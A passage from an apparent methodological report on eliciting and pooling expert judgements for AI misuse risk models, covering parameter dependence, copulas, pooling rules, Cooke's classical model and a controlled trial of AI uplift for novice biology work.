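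| Correlation | 90% range of the product, either way | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 340 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 1,450 | 18,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 6.4 million |

The bottom rows are unrealistic for a model that includes probabilities, which can't exceed 1. But even a correlation of 0.2 raises the expected harm about tenfold without changing the range of any parameter.

### Why the parameters are related

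*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) defines two quantities as independent for an expert if learning about one would not change her beliefs about the other. Two experts with different knowledge can therefore disagree about whether the same quantities are dependent. In misuse models, dependence has at least three sources: attackers' skill, experts' general outlook and attackers' reactions to safeguards.

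Skill matters because people who can get past a safeguard are probably also better at the rest of the attack. The following invented attackers have the same average values as the toy model:

| | Skilled | Unskilled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 10% | 90% | |
| Bypass probability | 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.2 |
| Success with AI help | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Success without AI help | 0.0064 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

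The uplift is 5 for both groups, as before. But the safeguard now leaves 648 expected deaths a year instead of 360, so it removes 35% of the risk instead of 64%. The simplest remedy is again to ask about each group separately.

An expert's general outlook can push all her answers in the same direction. Splitting the attackers into groups doesn't remove this effect, because it comes from the expert.

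Attackers also react to safeguards. In the toy model, the safeguard cuts the average chance of success from 0.005 to 0.0018. If attempts fell in the same proportion, from 20 to 7.2 a year, the safeguard would remove 87% of the risk. Attackers might instead try harder. If everyone the safeguard blocked tried once more, with an independent 0.2 chance of getting through, the overall bypass probability would be 0.36 and the safeguard would remove only 51% of the risk.

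A correlation between attempts and success describes what an expert would infer about attempts if she learned that success was rare. It can't represent how attackers would react if a safeguard made success rare. Organisers can ask about this reaction directly: "If a safeguard cut the average chance of success from 50 in 10,000 to 18 in 10,000, how many of every 100 attempts would still happen?" The modeller can then calculate attempts from the chance of success instead of drawing the two separately.

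### Questions about dependence

The table shows four ways to ask about a dependence. The last column gives the answers that correspond to a correlation of 0.5 if the parameters are jointly normal after a suitable transformation. Calculating the conditional median also requires assuming that both parameters are lognormal with equally wide ranges.

| Method | Example question | Answer under independence | Answer for a correlation of 0.5 |
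|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | "If s1 turned out to be above your median, how likely is it that H would be above yours?" | 50% | 67% |
| Conditional median | "If s1 turned out to be ten times your median, what would your new median for H be?" | Unchanged | 3.2 times as high |
| Concordance probability | "Of two randomly chosen attackers, A is better than B at getting past the filter. How likely is A to be better at the rest of the attack too?" | 50% | 67% |
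| Direct estimate | "What is the correlation between s1 and H, from −1 to 1?" | 0 | 0.5 |

Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, describe a percentile version of the conditional question. An expert learns that a man's height is at the 70th percentile and estimates the percentile of his weight. If she answers 60, the rank correlation is (60 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 0.5. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so it doesn't depend on the units or the shape of either distribution.

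Clemen and Reilly also explain that concordance questions work badly when an expert cannot easily imagine two cases to compare. An expert can easily imagine two men drawn from a population, but an endangered species of tree frog may have only one population, so the expert would have to imagine a second one with its own size and temperature. The average harm H poses the same problem because it has a single unknown value. Concordance questions therefore suit differences between attackers better than an expert's uncertainty about H.

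Some organisers ask experts to rate dependence in words instead of numbers. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, described by Werner and colleagues, converts such ratings into conditional probabilities. If p is the probability of the second error on its own, its probability after the first error is (1 + K × p)/(K + 1), where K is 19 for "low" dependence, 6 for "medium" and 1 for "high". If attackers have a 0.1 probability of beating each of two filters, their probability of beating both is 0.015 with low dependence, 0.023 with medium and 0.055 with high. The values of K come from work on human error, so they are only a starting point for discussing attackers.

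### Joining the curves with a copula

A simulation needs a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values. A copula builds one from the experts' separate curves. It is a joint distribution of percentiles, so it determines, for instance, how often one parameter is in its top tenth while another is in its bottom tenth. If F(x) is the probability that X is at most x, and G(y) is the probability that Y is at most y, then

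P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

where C is the copula. A theorem by the mathematician Abe Sklar shows that any joint distribution can take this form. The normal copula, a common choice, works as follows:

1. Draw two numbers from normal curves with the required correlation, say 1.28 and 0.52.
2. Convert them to percentiles, here the 90th and the 70th.
3. Take the 90th percentile of the expert's curve for one parameter and the 70th percentile of her curve for the other.
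4. Repeat this thousands of times.

Each parameter keeps the curve the expert gave it, and the copula changes only which values occur together.

Copulas with the same rank correlation can differ greatly in the extremes. With a normal copula and a correlation of 0.5, if one parameter is in its top 5%, the other has a 24% chance of being in its top 5% too. With a Gumbel copula, which links high values more strongly, the chance is 44% for the same Kendall rank correlation (the version based on concordance). Expected harm can depend mainly on cases where both parameters are extreme. Werner and colleagues cite the financial industry's widespread use of the normal copula before the crash as an example of poor practice. Organisers can ask experts directly: "If s1 turned out to be in your top 5%, how likely is it that H would be too?"

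### Which questions people answer coherently

Experts can easily give impossible answers about dependence. Suppose an expert estimates that an attacker has a 10% chance of beating filter A and a 1% chance of beating filter B, then says that half of those who beat A would also beat B. That would mean 5% of attackers beat both filters, although only 1% beat B. Correlations can also be inconsistent with each other. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, and so do Y and Z, the correlation between X and Z must be at least 0.62.

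*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six elicitation methods in two experiments. Direct estimates of the correlation were the most accurate, rarely led to contradictions and seemed easier to participants. According to Werner and colleagues, conditional probabilities were among the methods most prone to contradictions and ranked fourth for accuracy. Joint probabilities, where people estimate how likely two things are to happen together, were the least accurate. Concordance questions gave reasonably accurate answers with few contradictions.

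These results may not apply to specialists in AI misuse, because the participants were business students with some statistical training who judged familiar pairs such as height and weight. Other researchers consider direct estimates unreliable. Reviewers also disagree about what a scatterplot experiment by Gokhale and Press showed. Clemen and Reilly cite it as evidence that people with statistical training can judge correlations reasonably well, while Werner and colleagues cite it as evidence that even trained statisticians have difficulty.

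A study of 14 experts on air pollution in Alabama was also inconclusive. The three most accurate experts estimated correlations directly, but the experts who gave conditional probabilities did better on average in one comparison. The two groups worked with different versions of the model, which might explain the difference.

Conditional questions can also lead to what *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) calls "confusion of the inverse". In the example with two groups of attackers, 80% of skilled attackers get past the safeguard, but only 40% of those who get past it are skilled. An expert asked for one figure can easily give the other. Asking about frequencies helps, as in "Of 100 skilled attackers, how many would get past the safeguard?"

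A sensible choice is therefore to ask for correlations directly if the experts use them at work, and otherwise to ask about frequencies among 100 attackers. If the organisers have time for more answers, they should recruit more experts before adding more types of question. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that averaging correlation estimates from several people generally improved accuracy much more than averaging one person's answers to several types of question. Calibration questions about single quantities may not identify the best people to ask about dependence. In a rainfall study that Werner and colleagues describe, the experts who were best calibrated on single quantities were not the best at judging dependence.

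### How SaferAI links the steps of an attack

SaferAI represents each cyberattack as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect the probabilities of others. Murray and colleagues asked experts how likely each step was to succeed if the previous step had succeeded and the AI had reached a certain benchmark level. Multiplying these answers gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

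This captures much of the effect of skill. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at each step with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and an attack has ten steps. The calculated chance of success depends on what the experts assume about earlier steps:

| Assumption about earlier steps | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| None, so each step has a 50% chance | 0.1% |
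| The attacker completed the previous step | 8% |
| The attacker completed every earlier step | 17% |

The correct answer is 17%. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous step is enough because an attack fails if any step fails. That is true if experts picture an attacker who has completed every earlier step, but an expert who considers only the previous step will underestimate the risk. Questions could remove the ambiguity by saying explicitly that the attacker has completed all the earlier steps. The problem is probably smaller in SaferAI's models than in this example, because each model covers only one class of attacker.

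Murray and colleagues call the network "somewhat underparameterized" because it doesn't specify the chance of success at one step given success at any other. This becomes a problem when a modeller adds a safeguard, because people who get past it are more skilled than average. Multiplying the result by a bypass probability would therefore overstate the safeguard's effectiveness.

SaferAI handles some dependences within single questions. Attackers may use the same tactic several times, and a method that worked once may work again, so experts gave one probability for all uses of a tactic in an attack. Where an attacker can try two techniques and needs only one to work, the model treats their outcomes as independent. This overstates the chance of success if both depend on the attacker's skill. For the attackers in the table, with one try at each technique, assuming independence gives 75% instead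 of the true 59%.

The benchmark level represents another shared cause, because a more capable AI can help with several steps. It also affects the estimated number of attackers, so the experts could account for better AI attracting more criminals. But a safeguard doesn't change the benchmark score, so the network has no arrow through which a safeguard that lowers the chance of success would also discourage attempts.

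Murray and colleagues account for experts' general outlook by choosing one expert at random for each simulation run and drawing every parameter from that expert's curves. Suppose an optimist gives each of three steps a probability of 0.1, and a pessimist gives each 0.5. Their overall probabilities are 0.001 and 0.125, which average 0.063. If the modeller chose an expert separately for each step, the average would be 0.027, because most runs would mix the two experts' views.

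This method preserves disagreement between experts but not the dependence between one expert's errors. An expert who is unsure how useful AI is may give estimates that are all too low or all too high. SaferAI's experts gave a separate range for each parameter, and the network doesn't link those uncertainties once the benchmark level is fixed. Each expert's range for the total risk may therefore be too narrow. In the eight models that rely on simulated experts, drawing by expert probably also preserves less disagreement than it would with human experts.

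### How GovAI combines classes of attacker

Halstead and Righetti combine the five classes with the formula 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − p5), which assumes that whether one class attacks is independent of whether another does. They account for two important dependences before applying it. Willingness is conditional on being able to attack, so it doesn't have to be independent of capability. They also ask about the baseline and the AI scenario separately, which holds AI capability fixed across the classes.

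A leak of attack tools is another shared cause, because it could make several classes of attacker capable at once. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published advanced exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and attackers used them in WannaCry and NotPetya within three months.

Even without knowing the dependence, a modeller can calculate how much it could matter. The chance that at least one class attacks can't be lower than the largest individual chance or higher than the sum of all five. These bounds use the baseline medians from the worm survey:

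| Estimates | Lowest possible | Under independence | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2.9% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Experts | 32% | 38% | 41% |
| Superforecasters | 12% | 26% | 28% |

Assuming independence is therefore a minor weakness here. At worst, it roughly doubles the superforecasters' figure, far less than the ninefold gap between the researchers and the experts. A leak could have a larger effect on the number of attacks in a year, but the model counts only the first attack.

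### Asking about a few dependences and bounding the rest

Five parameters form ten pairs, and asking about all of them would exhaust most panels. The organisers can reduce the work by first finding out which dependences could change the decision:

1. Divide attackers into two or three classes by skill, and ask for the bypass probability and the chances of success for each class.
2. Ask how attempts would change if a safeguard lowered the chance of success, and calculate attempts from the answer.
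3. For each remaining pair, run the model with no dependence and with the strongest dependence that seems plausible.
4. Ask experts only about the pairs that could change the decision, then show them what their answers imply so that they can correct them.
5. Run the model with high and low values for the other pairs, both one at a time and together, and publish the range of results.

If the decision depends only on the relative risk reduction and the safeguard doesn't affect attempts, N and H cancel within each class. The organisers then need only each class's share of the risk and the dependences between b, s1 and s0.

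For step 5, *Fréchet bounds* give the widest range that the separate probabilities allow, as in the worm table. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends them where nobody has defensible information about a dependence, and copulas where some information exists. Experts can also narrow the bounds without giving an exact correlation. In an example from *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs* (2018), a model had six inputs, which form 15 pairs, and the researchers knew the dependence for only two pairs. Experts supplied upper and lower limits for the other 13 correlations, and a computer searched within those limits for the worst result.

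For the two filters, the chance of beating both could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. It can be zero only if the second filter catches everyone who beats the first, perhaps because the company designed it to do so. If the experts agree that people who beat one filter are at least as likely as others to beat the other, the lower bound rises to 0.01, and the second filter prevents between 0 and 72 deaths a year. A company that would install it only to prevent at least 100 deaths a year can decide against it without further estimates. If the company's threshold is 30 deaths, it also needs an estimate of the share of people who beat the first filter who would also beat the second. The second filter meets that threshold if the share is 62.5% or less.

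## Combining the experts' distributions

The modeller has several experts' distributions for each parameter and usually wants one result. Suppose three experts put a safeguard's bypass probability at 0.001, 0.02 and 0.3. The mean is 0.107 and the median is 0.02. In the toy model, AI help adds 800 expected deaths a year without a safeguard. With the safeguard, about 86 of those deaths remain if the modeller uses the mean and 16 if she uses the median. The relative risk reduction changes much less, from 71% with the mean to 78% with the median, because most attackers fail to get help in both cases.

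### The main pooling rules

Combining several distributions into one is pooling. The table gives the common rules, with the result of applying each to the three estimates.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | f(x) = w1 × f1(x) + … + wn × fn(x) | 0.107 |
| Logarithmic pool | f(x) = c × f1(x)^w1 × … × fn(x)^wn | 0.020 |
| Average of quantiles | Q(p) = w1 × Q1(p) + … + wn × Qn(p) | 0.107 |
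| Median | The middle estimate | 0.020 |
| Geometric mean of odds | o = (o1 × … × on)^(1/n) | 0.020 |

Here f1(x) is the first expert's probability density at x, Q1(p) is the value at her percentile p, and o1 is her odds, p/(1 − p) for a probability p. The weights w add up to 1, and c rescales the result so that total probability is 100%. The last rule is the logarithmic pool for a single yes-or-no event with equal weights. The median and the geometric mean of odds agree here only because 0.02 happens to lie about halfway between the lowest and highest estimates on a logarithmic scale.

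### What each rule does with disagreement

A linear pool is a mixture of the experts' distributions, equivalent to picking an expert at random and drawing a value from that expert's distribution. It suits a modeller who thinks one expert is probably right but can't tell which. It also preserves heavy tails. If one expert sees a 1% chance that an attack would kill more than a million people and another sees a chance of one in a million, the average is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 10,000.

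The logarithmic pool suits experts who hold different pieces of evidence. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives 0.04% to the bed they checked and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The logarithmic pool gives the third bed a 94.6% chance, which is much more sensible than the linear pool's 49.98%.

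One expert's very low probability can greatly reduce the result of the logarithmic pool, even if the expert has no good reason for it. If the expert who answered 0.001 had answered 0.00001, the mean of the three estimates would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.020 to 0.004. If any expert answers zero, the pooled answer is also zero.

The linear and logarithmic pools also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose two experts put the probability of a serious flaw in a classifier at 0.1 and 0.9, and a test then gives a result that both consider nine times as likely if the flaw exists. If the modeller uses the linear pool and averages before updating, the average of 0.5 becomes 0.9. If the experts update first, their probabilities become 0.5 and 0.99, which average 0.74. The logarithmic pool, which here is the geometric mean of the odds, gives 0.9 in either order.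 *Combining probability distributions* (2015) lists this property, called external Bayesianity, among the reasons the logarithmic pool is popular. A modeller who uses the linear pool after the experts update can also get 0.9 by giving more weight to the expert who thought the test result more likely.

Averaging quantiles means averaging the experts' 5th percentiles, their medians, and so on. The result can be a compromise that no expert believes. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. The averaged range is 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps neither.

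Researchers disagree about whether averaging quantiles is better than a linear pool. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of forecasting research, notes that averaging quantiles gives the same mean as the linear pool but a narrower distribution, and cites two comparisons that generally favoured it. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report the opposite for expert panels. In 18 of 33 studies, the averaged quantiles fitted the known answers so badly that a statistical test would reject them at the 5% level. These findings could both be right, because a linear pool makes the ranges too wide if individual forecasters are already well calibrated, but expert panels tend to give ranges that are too narrow and need the extra width.

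The median limits the influence of a single outlier, whether careless or well founded. If the expert who answered 0.3 had tested the safeguard and answered 0.9 instead, the median would still be 0.02, while the mean would rise to 0.307. The linear pool is therefore the safest default for estimating expected harm, provided the organisers first remove answers based on a misreading of the question.

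### When the panel splits into two camps

Suppose half of a panel thinks a safeguard nearly always works and half thinks it nearly always fails. The first camp puts the bypass probability at 0.05, with a 90% range of 0.024 to 0.10. The second puts it at 0.95, with a range of 0.90 to 0.976. If the curves are normal on the log-odds scale, the rules give:

| Rule | Pooled median | Pooled 90% range |
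|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.5 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.5 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| Average of quantiles | 0.5 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

With an uplift of 5, a bypass probability of 0.5 means the safeguard removes 40% of the risk, which nobody on the panel believes. The first camp expects a reduction of 76% and the second expects 4%. The linear pool at least has two peaks and gives less than a 0.1% chance that the bypass probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, while the other two rules put nearly all the probability in that range.

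The median of the experts' best guesses is unstable when the panel is split. If half the experts guess 0.05 and half guess 0.95, the median is 0.5, but one more expert on either side would move it to 0.05 or 0.95. In SaferAI's pilot, the two groups settled on different answers. The five final estimates for the most capable AI have a median of 70%, but one more estimate of 38% would have lowered it to 54%. The mean of the five estimates is 58%, which is far from every one of them.

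*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a proof that, for simple normal distributions, weighted averaging is unsatisfactory when estimates are far apart, and adds that experts' early estimates of climate change were far apart in this way. The average is still meaningful, however. A decision maker who thinks the camps are equally likely to be right should expect 400 of the 800 AI-added deaths to remain with the safeguard in place. But the number of experts in each camp doesn't show that the camps are equally likely to be right, because it depends on whom the organisers invited and who accepted.

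Pooling does little harm if both camps' estimates lead to the same decision. But suppose a company will release its AI model only if the safeguard removes at least 60% of the risk, and only the first camp's estimate meets that threshold. The pooled estimate of 40% falls short, but it hides the fact that resolving one disagreement could reverse the decision. A few weeks of red-teaming could probably show whether the bypass probability is closer to 5% or 95%, and the company should do that before relying on an average.

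If no such test exists, as with the number of attackers, the organisers should report the camps separately, giving each camp's size, its main argument and the evidence that would change its members' minds. However, a decision maker with two numbers can pick the more convenient one. Publishing the linear pool beside them makes this harder, because anyone who acts on one camp's estimate then has to explain why they gave the other camp no weight.

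### Cooke's classical model

The rules so far weight all experts equally unless the modeller has a reason to do otherwise. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model to calculate the weights from the experts' performance on calibration questions. Experts usually give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each question. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

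The calibration score measures how well the results fit those percentages. If s is the share of true values that fell in a bin, p is the share that should have, and N is the number of questions, then

T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

The score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose two experts each answer the same ten questions. The true values fall into expert A's four bins 0, 5, 4 and 1 times, which gives her a T of 1.5 and a C of 0.68. They fall into expert B's bins 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, so six of the ten lie outside his 90% ranges. His T is 15 and his C is 0.0018.

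The information score rewards narrow distributions. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r is the share of this interval that a bin covers, then

I = the average over the questions of the sum over the bins of p × ln(p/r)

An expert who spreads her probability evenly over the whole interval scores 0. If expert A's 90% ranges each cover a fifth of the interval, and each median is at the midpoint of both its range and the interval, she scores 1.15. If expert B's ranges are centered the same way but each cover a tenth of the interval, he scores 1.76.

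An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. Expert A's product is about 250 times expert B's, even though B's ranges are half as wide as A's. The analyst usually chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled distribution the best combined score on the calibration questions, then uses the resulting weights in a linear pool.

About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed would fail a calibration test at the 5% level, so the model often gives nearly all the weight to one or two experts.

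### Does weighting by performance help?

Analysts can rarely check the pooled answers to the questions they care about, so they test the weighting on calibration questions. They calculate the weights from some of these questions and use the rest to compare the weighted pool with an equally weighted one.

| Test | Performance weights did better |
|---|---|
| Colson and Cooke, same questions used to set and test the weights | 32 of 33 studies |
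| Cooke, each half of the questions used to predict the other | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Clemen, one question held back at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, about 20% of the questions held back | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues, about 20% held back | 42 of 49 studies |

The first row is weak evidence. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke's early comparisons tested the weights on the same questions, and with the same scores, that had been used to set them. Holding questions back for testing avoids reusing the questions but not the scores, and it shrinks the benefit of weighting. In the 33 studies, the combined score of the weighted pool was typically 3.4 times that of the equal pool on the original questions, but only 1.4 times on the questions held back. In the 49 studies, the weighted pool had a lower average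 calibration score than the equal pool on held-back questions (0.43 against 0.54), but its combined score was higher because it was more informative.

Cooke and colleagues also compared the methods by the distance between each prediction and the true value, which doesn't depend on the model's own scores. The error from averaging the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times the error from the median of a performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times the error from the median of an equally weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions, and the performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%. For one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to the true value of 200.

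The row for Clemen comes from a dispute over Cooke's classical method. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method works on new questions and encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, suggested that holding back one question at a time biases the test, because it gives more weight to experts who answered that question badly. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who put the chance of heads at 0.8 and 0.2. If the coin lands heads and tails equally often, both experts deserve the same weight. Removing one tail from the record makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, so the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. The argument is sound, but the bias should be smaller when experts differ greatly in skill.

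Cooke replied to the criticism about honesty that scoring each answer separately can favor an expert whose percentages are badly wrong. He imagined two experts who forecast rain for 1,000 days. The first gives forecasts from 5% to 95%, and it rains exactly as often as he says. The second gives the same range of forecasts, but it never rains when he says less than 50% and always rains when he says more. The second expert gets the better result under a standard score for individual forecasts. Critics could fairly reply that he is more useful, since anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the weather perfectly.

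Another objection is that experts may do well on a few questions by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly exchanging answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panels should resemble the scrambled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the experts' average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels, when chance would produce two or three such studies. This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better, though it doesn't mean that ten or fifteen questions reliably identify them. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 questions, analysts recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. For seven of the experts, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the set.

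Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, adds that the calibration score assumes the questions are independent. If several questions concern the same year and something unusual happened that year, a well-calibrated expert can miss all of them. In some of Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. Correcting for dependence between questions made the scores easier to interpret but didn't improve the pooled predictions, whereas dropping the optimised cut-off did. Without the cut-off, the weighted pool's error score on new questions was 13% to 19% lower than the equal pool's, compared with little or no improvement when it was used.

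Equal weights remove the need to write calibration questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's point that equal weights also avoid the uncertainty in assigning weights. For an AI panel with few good calibration questions, a sensible compromise is to use performance weights without a cut-off and also publish the equally weighted result.

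### Calibration questions for AI misuse

Calibration questions should resemble the questions the panel has to answer. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, a facilitator based them on past changes in food prices. Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to imagine the experiment that would settle each real question, then look for similar measurements that somebody has already made but not published. For the toy model, this might lead to the following questions:

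| Parameter | Possible calibration question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | How many attacks of a stated kind did police in a named region record last year? | Those attackers may not have used AI |
| Bypass probability | In a finished red-team exercise, what share of testers got usable help? | Testers may differ from attackers |
| Uplift | In a finished trial, how many times as many novices succeeded with AI as without? | A study task isn't an attack |
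| Harm given success | What did a named past cyberattack cost its victims in total? | The worst attacks have no precedent |

Anyone who worked on an exercise or trial would have to skip the question about it. Ten questions about one classifier would also be a poor test, because if the exercise that tested it used unusually skilled testers, every answer would be off in the same direction. The organisers should draw the questions from work on different safeguards, AI models and testing teams. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions carries less information than about 15 independent ones.

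Experience with questions like the one about attempts is discouraging. Calleo reanalysed a panel on political violence whose 21 calibration questions included the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016. All 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, and the classical model gave one of them 98% of the weight. After the correction for dependence, the 21 questions were equivalent to only about 11 independent ones, but the panel as a whole still looked poorly calibrated. So the classical model might show that nobody on an AI panel can estimate the number of attackers. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't supply a better estimate.

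Experts who are good at predicting red-team results may not be good at estimating the harm from an epidemic, so organisers should calculate experts' weights separately for each kind of parameter. This requires perhaps ten questions for each kind.

### Running the model before or after pooling

The AI studies have so far used simpler rules. The Forecasting Research Institute mainly reports medians, which limits the influence of extreme answers but can understate expected harm. In its later survey, the median outbreak risk was 0.3%. If the quarter of respondents who answered 1% or more averaged 5%, the mean of all the answers would be at least 1.25%. Calculating expected deaths requires the mean, and the mean and median can rank safeguards differently.

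In each run, SaferAI's method draws every parameter from one randomly chosen expert, which makes it a linear pool with equal weights. Murray and colleagues reject combining the experts' best guesses directly because they treat those guesses as modes, and an average of modes doesn't correspond to any useful feature of the pooled distribution. With their method, however, a single expert can dominate the mean. If eight experts' estimates imply annual losses of $1 million and the ninth's imply $100 million, the mean is $12 million, and the ninth expert accounts for 93% of it. The researchers should publish each expert's total so that readers can see when this happens.

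Drawing from one expert at a time amounts to running the model separately for each expert and pooling the results. The alternative is to pool each parameter first and run the model once, which can give a very different answer:

| | Bypass probability | Uplift | Relative risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.05 | 2 | 47.5% |
| Expert B | 0.5 | 20 | 47.5% |
| Mean of each parameter | 0.275 | 11 | 66% |

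The experts disagree about both parameters but agree exactly on how much the safeguard reduces risk. Expert A thinks the safeguard stops nearly all attackers but that AI accounts for only half of the risk. Expert B thinks AI accounts for nearly all of the risk but that half of the attackers get through. Pooling each parameter first gives two moderate values, which combine to a reduction that neither expert believes. Using geometric means doesn't fix this, since they give 68%.

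The calculation from the worm survey's medians has the same weakness. The median answers for willingness and capability may have come from different people, so the resulting 38% annual chance of an attack may not match any one expert's view. Running the model on each respondent's answers would show whether it does.

Running the model for each expert works only if every expert can estimate every parameter. On a panel chosen from a coverage table, the safeguard engineers can't usefully estimate parameters about laboratory work, nor can the biologists estimate those about classifiers. The modeller can instead draw one engineer and one biologist at random for each run, taking the bypass probability from the engineer and both chances of success from the biologist. This keeps each expert's estimates together without requiring anyone to guess outside their field.

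## Checking elicited uplift against controlled trials

No pooling rule can correct a mistake that most of the experts share, and a mistake about a parameter like the number of attackers may never be discovered. Uplift is easier to check because researchers can compare volunteers who have AI with volunteers who don't.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a research non-profit. In the summer of 2025, Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' laboratory experience. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in four-hour sessions. The organisers told them what to produce but not how. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety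 classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

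Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

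After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial, so that the more frequent successes on easier tasks could inform the estimates. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) and the chance of completing all three core tasks by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). A modeller who cubed the single-task figure would get 2.9, more than twice the estimate for all three tasks. Cubing doesn't account for the fact that people who pass one task are more likely to pass the others, or that the AI group did slightly worse at one of the three.

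AI probably helped a little. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In growing human cells, 69% of participants succeeded with AI and 55% without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%. That difference was statistically significant, but one significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence.

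### What 77 forecasters had expected

Before the trial's results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates. The table compares their median predictions with the trial's results. Hong and colleagues give the interval for the ratio, and the other intervals are calculated from their counts.

| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
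|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| 95% interval | 2% to 15% | 1% to 13% | −10 to 7 points | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The median biosecurity expert's predictions fell between those of the other two groups.

The 27% forecast was clearly wrong. If 27% of novices like these could succeed with AI, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes only about once in a million trials. The 12% forecast for the internet group could still be right, because a true rate of 12% would give five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time. At the 95% level, the trial excludes the 15-point gain implied by the medians but not the implied ratio of 2.25.

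For a safeguard, that last result matters most because relative risk reduction depends on the ratio. The trial is compatible with both a ratio of 2.62, at which a safeguard with a bypass probability of 0.2 would remove 49% of the risk from people like the participants, and a ratio of 1, at which it would remove none.

The trial is more informative about absolute gains. Righetti's bioterrorism scenario assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make influenza viruses. The trial's interval excludes a 10-point gain even on simpler tasks, so mid-2025 models probably did not have that large an effect.

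The result also weakens the case for inferring risk from test scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the experts' median estimate of the risk was five times as high if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test, which OpenAI's o3 soon did. The trial's AI group had access to o3 but still had no clear advantage in completing the core tasks.

### Were the superforecasters better than the specialists?

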